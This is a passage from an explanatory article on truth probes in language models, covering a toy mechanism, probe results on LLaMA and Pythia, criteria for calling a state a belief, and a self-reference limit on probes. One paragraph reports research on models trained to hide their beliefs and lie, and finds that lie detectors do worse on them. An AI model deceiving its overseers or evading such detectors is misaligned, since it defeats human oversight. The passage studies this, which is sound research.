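1. **Recall the attribute.** When the model attends to "France", it adds the vector for "Paris" as a prediction and subtracts the vector for "France".
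2. **Recall the subject.** When it attends to the stated attribute, it adds the vector for the subject that the attribute belongs to and subtracts the prediction vector for the attribute itself.
3. **Combine them.** For "France, Paris", the sum is −France + Paris + France − Paris, which is zero if all the weights are 1. For "France, Rome", it is −France + Paris + Italy − Rome, and nothing cancels.
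4. **Normalise.** The hidden state after a true pair is shorter, so dividing by its length enlarges the parts that are the same in every statement.

At the first attribute, the hidden state contains the sum from step 3 and two vectors of length 1, one for the token and one for its position. Attention averages over two tokens, which halves the sum. The squared length of the hidden state is then 2 after a true pair and 2 + 4 × ¼ = 3 after a false one. Dividing by the length leaves a position component of 1/√2 = 0.71 after a true pair and 1/√3 = 0.58 after a false one. A linear probe that uses only this component, with a threshold of 0.64, separates true pairs from false ones perfectly.

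Without the normalisation, no linear probe could separate the true pairs from the false ones. The hidden states for "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome" add up to the same vector as those for "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris". Any linear score therefore has the same total for the two true pairs as for the two false ones, so both true pairs can't score above a threshold while both false pairs score below it.

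Normalisation also lets the model use the signal. The model assigns a higher probability to the attribute it has memorised for the second subject when the first pair is true, and spreads its probability more widely when the first pair is false.

In a version that also learned its embeddings and attention, with ρ = 0.99, the model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but true and false sequences became linearly separable only after about 7,500. At roughly the same time, the model began giving the memorised attribute a lower probability in false sequences. The separation still appeared when 99.9 percent of sequences were true, but not when all of them were. In the simplest model, with fixed attention, it appeared even without false sequences, so the mechanism doesn't always require false statements in the training data.

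### How far the mechanism extends to real models

Ravfogel and colleagues checked the premise that false claims tend to appear together, using 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. About 2.1 percent of the events were marked "certainly false", and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak evidence for the premise, because an accurate article can report that an attack did not happen, so the labels don't necessarily mark false claims.

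The researchers also trained small transformers on pairs of ordinary factual sentences that were either both true or both false, and saw the same two phases. They trained each model on only one kind of fact, such as where people work, so the experiment doesn't explain why a truth direction would transfer from statements about cities to statements about Spanish words.

LLaMA-3-8B made the correct completion of a factual sentence 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the mean difference to the hidden states tended to raise that probability again, which fits the proposal that a truth signal influences the model's confidence in what it has memorised.

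Results from training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B are less clear. Ravfogel and colleagues placed either true or false statements before a factual sentence. The table shows how often the model's top prediction completed the sentence correctly, and how well a probe distinguished true preceding statements from false ones.

| Training step | Correct completions | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
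| 5,000 | 43.5% | 0.65 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

Memorisation and the truth signal grew together instead of in two separate phases. In Pythia, the separation built up gradually over many layers, and the researchers found no evidence that normalisation created it. They present their mechanism as one possible route and expect others.

In the artificial data, the "true" attribute is the one that most often follows a subject. A model trained this way would mark a misconception as true if it appeared more often than the correct claim. The mechanism explains how a network could represent whether a statement matches what it has memorised, which is the same as being true only when the memorised claims are correct.

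### When a truth signal counts as a belief

A signal that tracks the model's own stored information, right or wrong, begins to resemble a belief. The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for when it is helpful to call an internal state belief-like:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about matters on which the model could be expected to have information.
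- **Coherence:** its verdicts fit together logically. Giving 0.9 to "Lima is in Peru" and 0.8 to "Lima is not in Peru" would violate this.
- **Uniformity:** it works the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it when producing text.

A state can meet each criterion to varying degrees. The label-free probes in LLaMA-30B were nearly coherent under negation but barely accurate. The plain regression probe for birth years was accurate on its training examples, but pushing activations along its direction did not change the answers. Failures on negation are evidence against coherence, and failures on new domains are evidence against uniformity, although the best direction in a suitable layer may still do well on both.

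Some critics object that a language model can't have beliefs because it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans track the truth in some areas because doing so helped them reproduce. Tracking the truth could likewise help a model predict text, and whether it does is an empirical question.

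Researchers look for beliefs inside a language model because the usual ways of measuring people's beliefs don't work on it. An economist can ask someone for the probability *x* that a statement is true, then pay them 1 − (1 − *x*)² if it turns out true and 1 − *x*² if it turns out false. If the person's real degree of belief is *q*, the expected payment changes with *x* at the rate 2(*q* − *x*), so the person expects to earn the most by reporting *x* = *q*. A language model can't collect the payment, and nobody knows whether it has any preference for money.

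A probe's output isn't a direct measure of the model's confidence. The training loss depends on the probe's predictions, not on whether they match the model's degree of belief. In contrast-consistent search, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for two opposite statements give a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe towards extreme values even if the model is uncertain.

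Testing a belief detector properly requires models whose beliefs are known independently of the detector. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, used 13 models trained to hide a belief, and verified the belief from the reasoning text they wrote before answering. When a prompt induced the lying, two kinds of probe and a classifier based on output probabilities had detected lies better in more capable models, but all three did much worse on the models trained to hide a belief. A judge that read the reasoning text still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney selected models whose reasoning text revealed their beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

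### A sentence about the probe's own score

Even a direction that met all four criteria could not classify every sentence correctly. In *Truth is not a direction*, Jansma shows this with a sentence about the probe itself: "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." The sentence is true exactly when the probe labels it false, so either label is wrong.

The argument adapts the logician Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for all of its own sentences. English can describe a probe and its score, so no probe can score every English sentence correctly. The argument also applies to nonlinear classifiers and to methods that don't use hidden states, so it doesn't count against linear directions in particular.

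Jansma also tried it on a Qwen3.5-4B probe trained on 120 sentences. The probe classified 94 percent of 36 new sentences correctly (AUROC 0.98), but its scores on sentences like the one above followed no sensible pattern. The probe had no general difficulty with self-reference, since it correctly scored "This sentence is written in English".

Allowing degrees of truth between 0 and 1 helps with the simplest paradox. If "This sentence is not true" has the value *x*, it must also have the value 1 − *x*, and *x* = ½ satisfies both. But "This sentence has a truth score less than 0.5" brings the problem back. Any value below 0.5 makes the sentence completely true, which requires a value of 1, and any other value makes it completely false, which requires 0. Ruling out such sentences would restrict what the language can express.

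The argument has little force for ordinary facts, and Jansma still considers truth probes useful. The location of Lima doesn't depend on any probe's score, and nothing in the argument prevents a probe from classifying every statement about cities correctly. The sentence about the probe's score isn't a true paradox, because the probe returns a definite score, which makes the sentence definitely true or false. The probe just misclassifies it. A second probe could classify that sentence correctly, but it would fail on the corresponding sentence about its own score.
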